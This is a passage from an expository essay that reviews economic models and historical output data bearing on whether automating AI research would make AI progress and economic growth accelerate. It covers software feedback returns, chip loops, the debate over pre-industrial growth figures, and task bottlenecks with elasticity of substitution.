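These adjustments are reasonable, but each is large compared with the distance between 1.2 and the threshold. Removing the adjustment for more capable researchers lowers the estimate to about 0.6, at which progress would slow down, while removing the one for larger computers instead raises it to about 2.1. Forethought acknowledges this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

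The estimates also depend on one another. Davidson's work with Eth and with Houlden draws heavily on the same research that Epoch AI summarised, and Ho and Whitfill used similar methods on some of the same fields. When several of these analyses find an r somewhat above one, their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

### More researchers and better researchers

Tadepalli objects to combining quantity and quality in one number. The usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same problem arises when the formula treats many copies of a weak AI system as equal to a strong one.

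His model therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually slow the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both have returns above one, and the lower return determines the pace.

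He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability figure comes from the growth of METR's time horizon. When he randomly samples all the inputs to reflect their uncertainty, an explosion happens in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

Unlike most earlier models, this one doesn't require full automation. The share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still explode if that share shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, so the 49% covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour fast enough.

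The largest source of uncertainty in his result is the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases where that progress is slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing everything else combined would remove 24%. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could probably narrow that range with data they already have, which would do more to settle the question than another model would.

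### How much progress would fit into a year

Forethought's simulation estimates how fast progress would become and how far it would go before it slowed. It begins when an AI company first automates all of its research. Davidson and Houlden define this as the point when the company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which increases research labour 900-fold. The simulation holds computing power fixed from then on.

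Their first parameter is the immediate speed-up, which would be much smaller than 900-fold, partly because experiments still need chips. In their simple economic model, making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because some of the work overlaps. The combined speed-up is about 15-fold.

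Survey estimates from five AI researchers imply a speed-up of about 10-fold when they were asked for a total, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, reasoning that weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easier improvements.

The next parameter is r, with the median of 1.2 and the range given above. The last is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume that training the first AI able to do all the research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be roughly a 10,000-fold gain.

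They also think software could become far more efficient than the brain. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives learning anything relevant to AI research, and they can't copy what they know directly into someone else's head. In total, they estimate that 6 to 16 factors of ten of improvement are possible. Better software and more chips have together improved training by about a factor of ten a year recently, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They admit that much of this estimate is guesswork.

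Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

| Total progress, at the recent rate | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means a year of recent progress from software and chips combined. They assume that each contributed half, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of combined progress. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast unless someone discovers a very different way of building AI.

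Feedback speeds up progress only slightly in their typical case. In the simulation, each doubling of software takes 2^(p·(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p measures how much extra parallel labour helps. At the median values of 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. The acceleration also ends early, because r falls steadily as software improves and drops below one about a sixth of the way to the limit.

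Most of the speed in the median case therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump. Making software progress eight times faster makes overall progress four times faster, so the simulation can produce three years of progress in one year with hardly any further acceleration. The feedback loop matters much more in the extreme cases, where r is high and the limits are far away.

This makes the result fairly robust to errors in r, but more dependent on an estimate based on small surveys and a simple formula. Chan and colleagues rely on the loop and leave out the initial jump, while Forethought relies mostly on the jump. Both predict rapid progress, but evidence that r is well below one would undermine Chan and colleagues' prediction much more than Forethought's.

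### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

A software loop that would fade by itself might continue if AI systems also designed better chips and AI companies spent their growing revenue on more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, improvements in chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. These loops reinforce one another, so the overall chance is higher than any of the three, though the loops that involve chips would take longer to start.

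In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put these loops into one model. They describe the economy as a network in which progress in one kind of research helps the others. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI workers, and those workers can then improve software, chips and other technology. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

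A simplified version with only software and chips shows how the parts add up. Suppose that the number of AI researchers depends on the quality of both, and that AI does a certain share of the research tasks in each field. If tasks combine in the standard way (the Cobb-Douglas form, where more of one input can always make up for less of another), growth is explosive when

(share automated in software × r for software) + (share automated in chips × r for chips) > 1

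Bloom and colleagues estimated r for chips at about 5. If r for software is only 0.8, a software loop fades even when fully automated. Also automating 5% of chip research adds 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05. That is above 1, so growth accelerates. If r for software is 1.4 and AI does the same share of tasks in both fields, growth accelerates once that share passes about 16%.

The figure of 5 is probably too high for this purpose. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured research by total spending, which includes equipment as well as people, and that r is lower if only labour increases.

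The full model, which includes the economic loop and other technologies, has a slightly lower threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector, from research to the production of ordinary goods. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate of output, so the last few percentage points before the threshold have a very large effect. Chip research is especially important because its returns have diminished so slowly. The authors estimate that automating one task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

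If the loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold, output could still take many decades to reach the model's singularity. But in a simulation that Davidson and colleagues base on recent trends in AI, the singularity comes within six years, with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated everywhere else.

The 13% is hard to take literally. The Cobb-Douglas form means that enough AI workers on a small share of tasks can raise total output without limit, even if nobody gets faster at the rest. Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work that people did two centuries ago, and growth didn't explode. Those machines differ from AI in that they couldn't do research, but the comparison still suggests that the remaining tasks hold output back more than this form allows. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can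 still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation may therefore matter more than any fixed percentage.

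## What the historical output record can and cannot show

People who extrapolate from world history agree that growth rose enormously over the past three centuries, but they disagree about the several thousand years before that. If growth had been speeding up ever since people began to farm, the industrial revolution continued an old trend, as Roodman's hyperbola implies. If growth had been slow and roughly steady, something new happened around 1700 or 1800, and a hyperbola fits the whole record mainly because it can bend to follow that change. Settling this would require reliable figures for about 5000 BCE to 1700 CE, when hardly anyone was counting people or output.

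### Where the ancient figures come from

World output is population multiplied by output per person. Between 10,000 BCE and year 1, output per person barely rises in Roodman's series, while population rises 42-fold. Ancient economic growth in the series is therefore almost entirely population growth, and estimates of it are only as reliable as the population figures.

Roodman takes these figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Kremer also used. For 1500 onwards, he mostly uses Maddison's estimates, and for dates before 10,000 BCE he uses three figures from Edward Deevey (1960). Hanson preferred newer research for the earliest dates, but one of his figures seems to come from an arithmetic error. The 1984 paper behind it multiplies an inhabited area by a population density and gets half a million people, but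 Roodman did the same multiplication and got 9.65 million.

Maddison also estimated income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, which probably gives the wrong direction of change for the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. DeLong, whose output series Hanson used, took the relationship between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War and applied it to earlier periods. His estimates of income rise substantially between years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's fall slightly. DeLong also added a fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this out because goods improved before 1800 too, by an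 amount he can't measure.

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2023) that, for most countries, the population figures before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are "little more than guesses", as are many of the later ones. The atlas dates from 1978, so economists who use it also miss what demographers have learned since. McEvedy and Jones were fairly open about their methods, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." A more serious problem for this debate is that they often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. An economist who then uses population to measure economic growth is partly measuring what McEvedy and Jones believed about growth. The Long Now Foundation notes that Acemoglu and the growth theorist Oded Galor have also leaned heavily on the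 atlas, so the problem extends well beyond forecasts of AI.

Guinnane's criticism is mainly about individual countries. A world total could be more accurate if the errors partly cancel out, but they won't if they all come from the same general idea of how ancient populations grew. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. He borrows rough error margins from a database that climate modellers use, which are 25% either way in 1700, 75% in year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE.

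### Growth between farming and industry

The table shows average growth rates calculated from Roodman's output series.

| Period | Growth in world output per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 1,200 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 550 |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 370 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 |
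| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 49 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–2019 | 3.8% | 18 |

The growth rate of world output clearly rose after 1700, but the earlier pattern is much less clear. Growth in the first millennium CE was only a third as fast as in the millennium before. Output was about 50 times larger in 1500–1700 than in 5000–1000 BCE and grew about three times as fast, which implies a scale exponent B of about 0.3. With Roodman's B of 0.55, it would have grown more than eight times as fast. If the comparison starts with 10,000–5000 BCE instead, the implied B is about 0.7, so changing one interval at the most uncertain end of the record more than doubles the estimate.

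Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, found the same sensitivity in the pre-industrial evidence. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Kremer's to population figures up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. As he added later figures one by one, B became significantly greater than zero only once the data reached about 1750.

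The result changes if longer intervals are given more weight, which is reasonable when some cover 5,000 years and others a century. B is then significantly above zero for most of the record. But this is mostly due to the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, B again can't be distinguished from zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

Fitting the equation to the whole record, as Kremer did, doesn't solve the problem. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Growth in that world accelerates only once, yet the regression would still produce a B significantly above zero. A positive B for the whole record therefore mostly confirms that growth is faster now than it used to be.

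Archaeologists offer some evidence that doesn't depend on McEvedy and Jones. They estimate changes in a region's population by counting the human remains, pieces of charcoal and other deposits that date from each period. Most of the resulting graphs show a sudden burst of growth, often around the start of intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or declines. This is weak evidence against steady acceleration. Christiano replied to Garfinkel that an accelerating process with random shocks would produce similar bursts, and that such counts may be a poor guide to population when people are changing how they live. Garfinkel himself sees about a one-in-three chance that these data are nearly useless for this question.

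Christiano also has a simple argument that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. Output rose about fivefold between year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have risen 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but in Roodman's series it rose only about 50-fold. No plausible error in the ancient figures could explain the difference.

The argument is much weaker if it uses data only up to 1500, before most of the changes that led to industry. If the true population in year 1 was 50% higher than the usual estimate, growth from then until 1500 might have been only twofold. Extending that rate back over the previous 10,000 years gives 100-fold growth, which is close enough to the recorded figure that errors in the estimates could explain the difference. Christiano provisionally accepts that the data aren't good enough to show whether growth was accelerating in the period leading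 up to the industrial revolution.

### A change of regime

Garfinkel leans towards a different explanation, in which a fairly brief transition turned a slow-growing economy into a fast-growing one. Most of the prominent economic historians he has read hold some version of this view. In Robert Allen's version, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so it was profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and England had cheap coal to run them. Once invention was profitable, it sustained itself, and other countries then copied the machines.

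This account more easily explains why the industrial revolution began in Britain. China had about 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, but most historians think it made very little technological progress at the time. A theory in which more people produce more ideas would seem to predict that the revolution would begin in China. Modern history also shows that factors other than a small population can hold back growth. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, and the main difference between them was their institutions.

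Energy may have been another barrier. Before coal, nearly all the energy for work came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Waterwheels were another source, but they could only power things right next to them. Garfinkel thinks these constraints put a soft limit on output per person until fossil fuels removed it.

Garfinkel also doubts that innovation caused much of the growth just before industrialization. After 1492, traders brought maize and potatoes from the Americas to Europe and Asia, where farmers could grow them on land too poor for wheat or rice. China's population seems to have more than doubled in the eighteenth century. But in estimates he cites, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Some of the acceleration in the table may therefore come from a one-time transfer of crops.

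Conversely, an important innovation may barely change total output, so output is an unreliable measure of innovation in both directions. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the same discussion that a remarkable advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

Christiano's main reply is that Garfinkel's explanation has too many parts. If growth depended on energy, education, law, trade and attitudes to progress, it would accelerate gradually unless these changed at about the same time. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, and that historians can partly explain how one change led to another, though he admits that their accounts are never quite satisfying. Christiano also points out that the random shocks in a model like Roodman's can shift events by about 500 years, so it would not be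 surprising for Britain to industrialise a century or two before China.

Garfinkel and Christiano also disagree about how much each period should count. Garfinkel's basic regression doesn't give the modern figures any special weight, and he leaves them out when testing the theory. Christiano expects growth to speed up after a certain number of doublings, so he gives more weight to periods with many doublings. World output doubled about eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1700 and seven and a half times between 1700 and 2019. By that measure, the past three centuries contain almost half of the evidence, and they show growth accelerating in several steps. Garfinkel replies that those centuries could equally be one long transition, and that both theories have to explain them.

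The industrial revolution seems better described as a change of regime. The main evidence for this concerns where it happened and what people used for energy. That evidence comes from economic historians, and the world output figures add very little to it.

### Whether B is zero, one or in between

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too strict a version of the theory. Garfinkel defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate that rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which requires B to equal 1. But growth accelerates whenever B is above zero. Showing that B is less than 1 might refute Kremer, but it is consistent with Roodman's own estimate of 0.55.

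Garfinkel agreed that the more important hypothesis is that B is above zero. He had started by testing whether B was 1 and had only partly revised the document, which he admitted made it confusing and potentially misleading. He kept the stricter version for the archaeological evidence because those graphs are too rough to distinguish zero from anything much smaller than 1. He said he would count an estimate for 5000 BCE to 1700 CE as consistent with hyperbolic growth if it wasn't significantly below 0.5.

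His range of −0.2 to 0.5 clearly excludes 1. It includes zero, but its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate for world population, 0.56 with a standard error of 0.07. The pre-industrial figures are therefore too weak to distinguish steady growth from the amount of acceleration Roodman finds.

The range might be narrower with a better method. Roodman generated thousands of artificial histories in which B was 0.55 and tried to recover it from each. Estimates from a regression like Kremer's had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's method. Garfinkel used the less precise kind of regression, and he acknowledges that Roodman's method might give a different result. But the artificial histories follow Roodman's equation exactly, and real history may not, so the test only shows how precise his method would be if the equation were correct.

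Part of the disagreement comes from their different aims. Garfinkel mainly wants to know whether Kremer's theory explains the industrial revolution, so he looks for acceleration before it. Roodman wants to forecast, so discarding the past three centuries would make little sense. He also argues that critics need to specify how far reality can deviate from a model and in what pattern. Otherwise any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the forecaster can call every mismatch an error.

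### Roodman's checks on his own model

Roodman applied this standard to his own model. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 in his preferred version lowered B to 0.43 and moved the median date of infinite output to 2073. In that version, and in those that start in one million BCE, he could reject the hypothesis that output had grown at a constant average rate throughout. But nobody in this debate believes that hypothesis, so rejecting it lends his model little support. The test provides no evidence against Garfinkel's alternative, in which the growth rate changed once, around the industrial revolution.

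His check raises or lowers all the ancient figures together, which mostly preserves the pattern of faster and slower periods. The check is less reassuring than it seems because an error in a single figure, such as population in year 1, could make growth look faster before that date and slower after it, or the reverse.

The choice of final year matters more. With data ending in 2000, the median date of infinite output is 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moves it sixteen years later, to 2047. With DeLong's figures up to 2000, Roodman's median is 2022, which has already passed. A median leaves an even chance of a later date, so passing it doesn't refute the model. But if the model is right, the median should not keep moving later as data are added.

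Income per person in the leading economies is another useful test, because poorer countries can't grow by catching up forever. Roodman used France, which was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has good records, including wages for work on Chartres Cathedral. B rises to 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.26, and the median date for infinite income is 2065, give or take 43 years. The model also fits the data poorly. When it starts in 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated France reaches infinite income before 6600 BCE.

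French income per person was $1,853 in 1400 and $1,867 in 1820, in 2011 dollars, and then rose 21-fold by 2019. Incomes also stay flat for a long time in Kremer's theory, so this apparent change in growth regime is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Roodman warns that his equation suits world output better than income per person, which depends on how output and population affect each other.

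When fitted only to earlier data, the model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it in recent decades. These tests effectively begin around 1500, because the fitting procedure often fails with fewer data points. They therefore can't show whether the model would have predicted growth in the ancient world.

In the version fitted to all the data, each figure since 1960 falls lower in its predicted range than the one before, and such runs would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). The slowdown is also a problem for Hanson's model. It best fits a single transition that is now over. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, and puts significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

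### If the historical fit fails

Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of Roodman's projection. In his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would happen to his argument if better data showed no long-run acceleration. He calls the data's fit to an accelerating curve ambiguous. His best guess is that they fit reasonably well, but he is far from confident.

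Without the curve, Karnofsky would turn to Hanson's growth modes, which also suggest a dramatic acceleration this century or soon after. He quotes Hanson's example of a new mode in which output doubles every two years, which is slow by the standards of his forecast. Even if that mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would end after forty years. Karnofsky concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

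The argument about AI depends less on history than either extrapolation does. Karnofsky expects explosive growth because most mainstream growth models predict it once machines can do all the work of research and production. The historical curve is additional evidence that this kind of feedback can happen, so his case would be somewhat weaker without it, but the models would be unaffected. He also uses history to answer people who demand exceptional proof for any forecast that breaks with constant growth. Separate growth modes would serve this purpose almost as well as a smooth curve, because growth wasn't constant in either case.

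This seems right about the models, but Karnofsky considers only the most favourable alternative. Garfinkel thinks that if growth wasn't hyperbolic, it was most likely irregular within each era, with a rough ceiling on its rate. We couldn't use that history to calculate when the next era would begin or how fast it would grow. Davidson's argument would also lose some support, because he infers from history that growth accelerated while output could produce more workers and stopped accelerating when it no longer could. If growth wasn't accelerating before 1700, there is much less evidence that the feedback ever worked this way.

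Even so, Garfinkel thinks someone convinced that growth has jumped twice should give a probability above 50% to at least one more jump, though this doesn't indicate when that would happen. Christiano sums up his reading of the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not". He considers that enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He judges the timing by looking at the technology itself.

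## Compute and tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90% of an office's work 100 times as fast as people did, while the other 10% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 10.9 hours, with 0.9 for the automated part and 10 for the rest. The office completes about nine times as many projects. With infinitely fast AI it would complete only ten times as many, because the part that isn't automated would still take 10 hours. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

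Even the ninefold gain requires that everyone who did the automated work can switch to the remaining tenth. If only the original specialists can do that part, they are as busy as before and the office completes no more projects.

Most arguments for explosive growth concern a world in which machines can do all the work. A world in which they can do only 90% or 99% of it may look very different, depending mainly on how easily plentiful inputs can substitute for scarce ones.

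### What the elasticity of substitution measures

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. The usual formula for combining two kinds of tasks, X₁ and X₂, into output Y is

Y = (a·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + b·X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where a and b are the weights of the two tasks.

If σ is above one, the exponents inside the bracket are positive, so an unlimited supply of X₁ produces unlimited output even without any X₂. If σ is exactly one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, X₁^a·X₂^b, and output can still grow without limit but requires some of both tasks. If σ is below one, the exponents are negative, so as X₁ grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero and output comes to depend on X₂ alone. At σ = 0, the tasks are used in fixed proportions, and any X₁ beyond that proportion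 adds no output without more X₂.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a simple formula for how much such tasks hold output back. Suppose AI provides an unlimited supply of tasks that now account for a share s of output, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

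(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases.

| Tasks in unlimited supply | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | infinite |
| Cognitive work (a third of output) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | infinite |
| 95% of output | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. Even perfect, free and unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by only about 19% (they give 18%).

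The gain is small partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so the displaced office workers produce nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly 4 percentage points to annual growth, which is a boom but well short of explosive growth.

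### Why two centuries of automation left growth steady

In an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one, automation raises both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. Yet both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, even as machines took over more tasks.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this by combining automation with an elasticity of substitution below one. They build on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, the standard example, tractors and fertiliser made food so cheap that people now spend a small part of their income on it, and most of the economy consists of things that are harder to improve. Baumol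 called this the "cost disease". Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Automating a new task raises machines' share of income, while making existing machines cheaper and more plentiful lowers it. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy grows at a steady rate, and machines' share of income settles at about a third. People keep earning about two-thirds of all income even though the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero.

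This helps explain how machines could take over most of the work people did in 1800 without causing a growth explosion. It is only a possible explanation, though, because Aghion and colleagues chose the pace of automation that produces steady growth. They say that economists don't know enough to predict that pace, and a different pace would produce a different growth path.

### Measuring past automation

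To estimate the pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches and summarises sources, to list essential tasks in several American industries and in private business as a whole. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about a decade. By these estimates, private businesses had automated 33% of their tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

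They use these figures and official productivity data to calculate how much faster machines improved at their tasks than people did at theirs. The gap was at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business and 9.5 in the computer industry. By this accounting, firms that kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Nearly all the benefit came from moving work from people to machines, which were improving faster.

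The weak point is the AI system's estimate of how many tasks firms automated. If the true pace was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. They mark the March 2026 version as preliminary. It gives a minimum gap of 3 points, down from 5 in a February abstract that used a slightly different definition and appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026).

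There is better evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates reflect firms' ability to automate new tasks, so substitution between a fixed set of tasks should be harder still.

A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share of income that businesses pay for it should have risen enormously. Instead, that share rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one.

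AI's share of output could shrink in the same way as AI becomes abundant. But the computer figures reflect both of the forces that Aghion and colleagues describe. Cheaper computing lowers the share, and computers' spread into new tasks raises it. The share rose for a while in the 1990s, and it fell when the first force outweighed the second. AI could take a growing share of income, even with σ at 0.3, if it spread into new tasks much faster than computers did.

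### From 2.5% growth to infinite income

Jones and Tonetti then use their accounting to make a forecast. In their model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They use Bloom and colleagues' value of one-third for r and assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. They run one version in which AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

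| | AI continues the past pattern | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2% now, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive, but not visibly so this century | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Eventually falls to about 0.5% | Eventually falls to about 0.5% |

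On the slower path, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines can eventually do everything or a few tasks will always need people. So forecasters couldn't use growth figures from the coming decades to determine which of the two long-run outcomes to expect.

Jones and Tonetti stress that the explosion is slow on the faster path, taking about forty years even under assumptions they consider extreme. The forty years start around 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, but actual growth is about half that. The explosion would therefore come later if machines elsewhere in the economy only now began to improve at the computer industry's pace.

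Whether growth explodes in the model depends on a number they call Φ, which measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's productivity growth + automation rate/(1−σ)) / current growth of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above one, and settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times the population growth rate if Φ is below one. The computer version has a Φ of about 2, so its growth explodes. The version based on past patterns has a Φ of 0.95, just below the threshold, so its growth would eventually settle at 19% a year.

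Because 0.95 is close to the threshold, small changes in the inputs greatly affect long-run growth. With σ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a Φ of 1.3, and growth explodes. If the past pace of automation was half the measured pace, Φ is about 0.57, and long-run growth is only 1.3% a year. The model therefore supports a slow start much better than it supports any claim about long-run growth.

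### How fast automation would have to be

The term automation rate/(1−σ) also shows how growth can become explosive while some tasks still need people. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks. Those tasks then have more people on average, so they limit total output less. With automation at its historical pace of 1.7% a year and a σ of 0.3, the term adds about 2.4 percentage points to growth.

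By the same formula, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. At that pace, the share of tasks done by people would fall from 19% in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's measure, to about 7% after five years and 2.4% after ten. The pace would be roughly five times that of automation in the computer industry, the fastest in their data.

Davidson and colleagues also find, in their model of linked research fields, that fast enough automation can outrun the bottlenecks. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's results, because both sides can accept the formula and disagree about the pace of automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to the economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. That seems right. Economists have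 decent evidence for one part of that belief, that σ is below one, but much less for the other, that AI will automate tasks about as slowly as earlier machines did.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the second part. Bayesian Investor heard Jones present the work and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The post gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, but the figure in the March version of the paper is slightly under 10%.

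The computer industry's pace is the fastest in the historical data, but the model does not treat it as an upper limit. The data come from machines that firms had to design separately for each task. One AI system can already do parts of many jobs, so it could in principle start doing thousands of tasks in the same year.

The last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers are superb at inverting them. He thinks growth will speed up only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. To keep growth at 30%, machines would have to take over a fifth of the remaining tasks each year, even as those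 tasks became harder.

### Learning the remaining tasks from data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how difficult tasks might become easier for machines as the economy produces data about them. In the model, every time a person or machine does a task, the work leaves data, such as a law firm's case files or a recording of someone dealing with a customer. Developers use the data to train AI systems that do the task better, and firms use these systems instead of people once they are good and cheap enough.

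Farboodi and colleagues first hold capital fixed. If tasks complement one another, the economy still moves towards full automation, because it needs output from every task and therefore produces data about every task. But progress becomes very slow. The share of tasks that people do declines as a power law, for example in proportion to 1/time. In that case, if the share took twenty years to fall to 10%, it would take another twenty to reach 5% and forty more to reach 2.5%. Under a constant automation rate, each halving would take the same amount of time.

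In this version, wages stop rising in the long run. Cheaper automated goods make each worker's output more valuable, but machines keep taking over workers' tasks, and the two effects eventually cancel out. Farboodi and colleagues describe this as labour training its own replacement.

If people can invest output in more machines, output instead reaches infinity at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data quickly becomes less useful and machines wear out fast. The fully automated economy in Davidson's argument, Y = A·K, illustrates why. Any lasting rise in A, the productivity of machines, raises the growth rate. Here more production leaves more data, which raises A, and A doesn't fall back because data never wears out. If A rises with even a small power of Y, growth becomes hyperbolic. This singularity requires both more data and more machines, since either alone would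 produce only finite growth.

Earlier models of this kind often assumed that capital could easily replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution above one. William Nordhaus, for example, made this assumption in his work on an economic singularity, along with a second, that machines improve at a fixed rate set outside the model. Farboodi and colleagues need neither assumption. In their model, a machine can fully replace a person at any given task once it has enough data. As this happens in one task after another, fewer tasks remain as bottlenecks.

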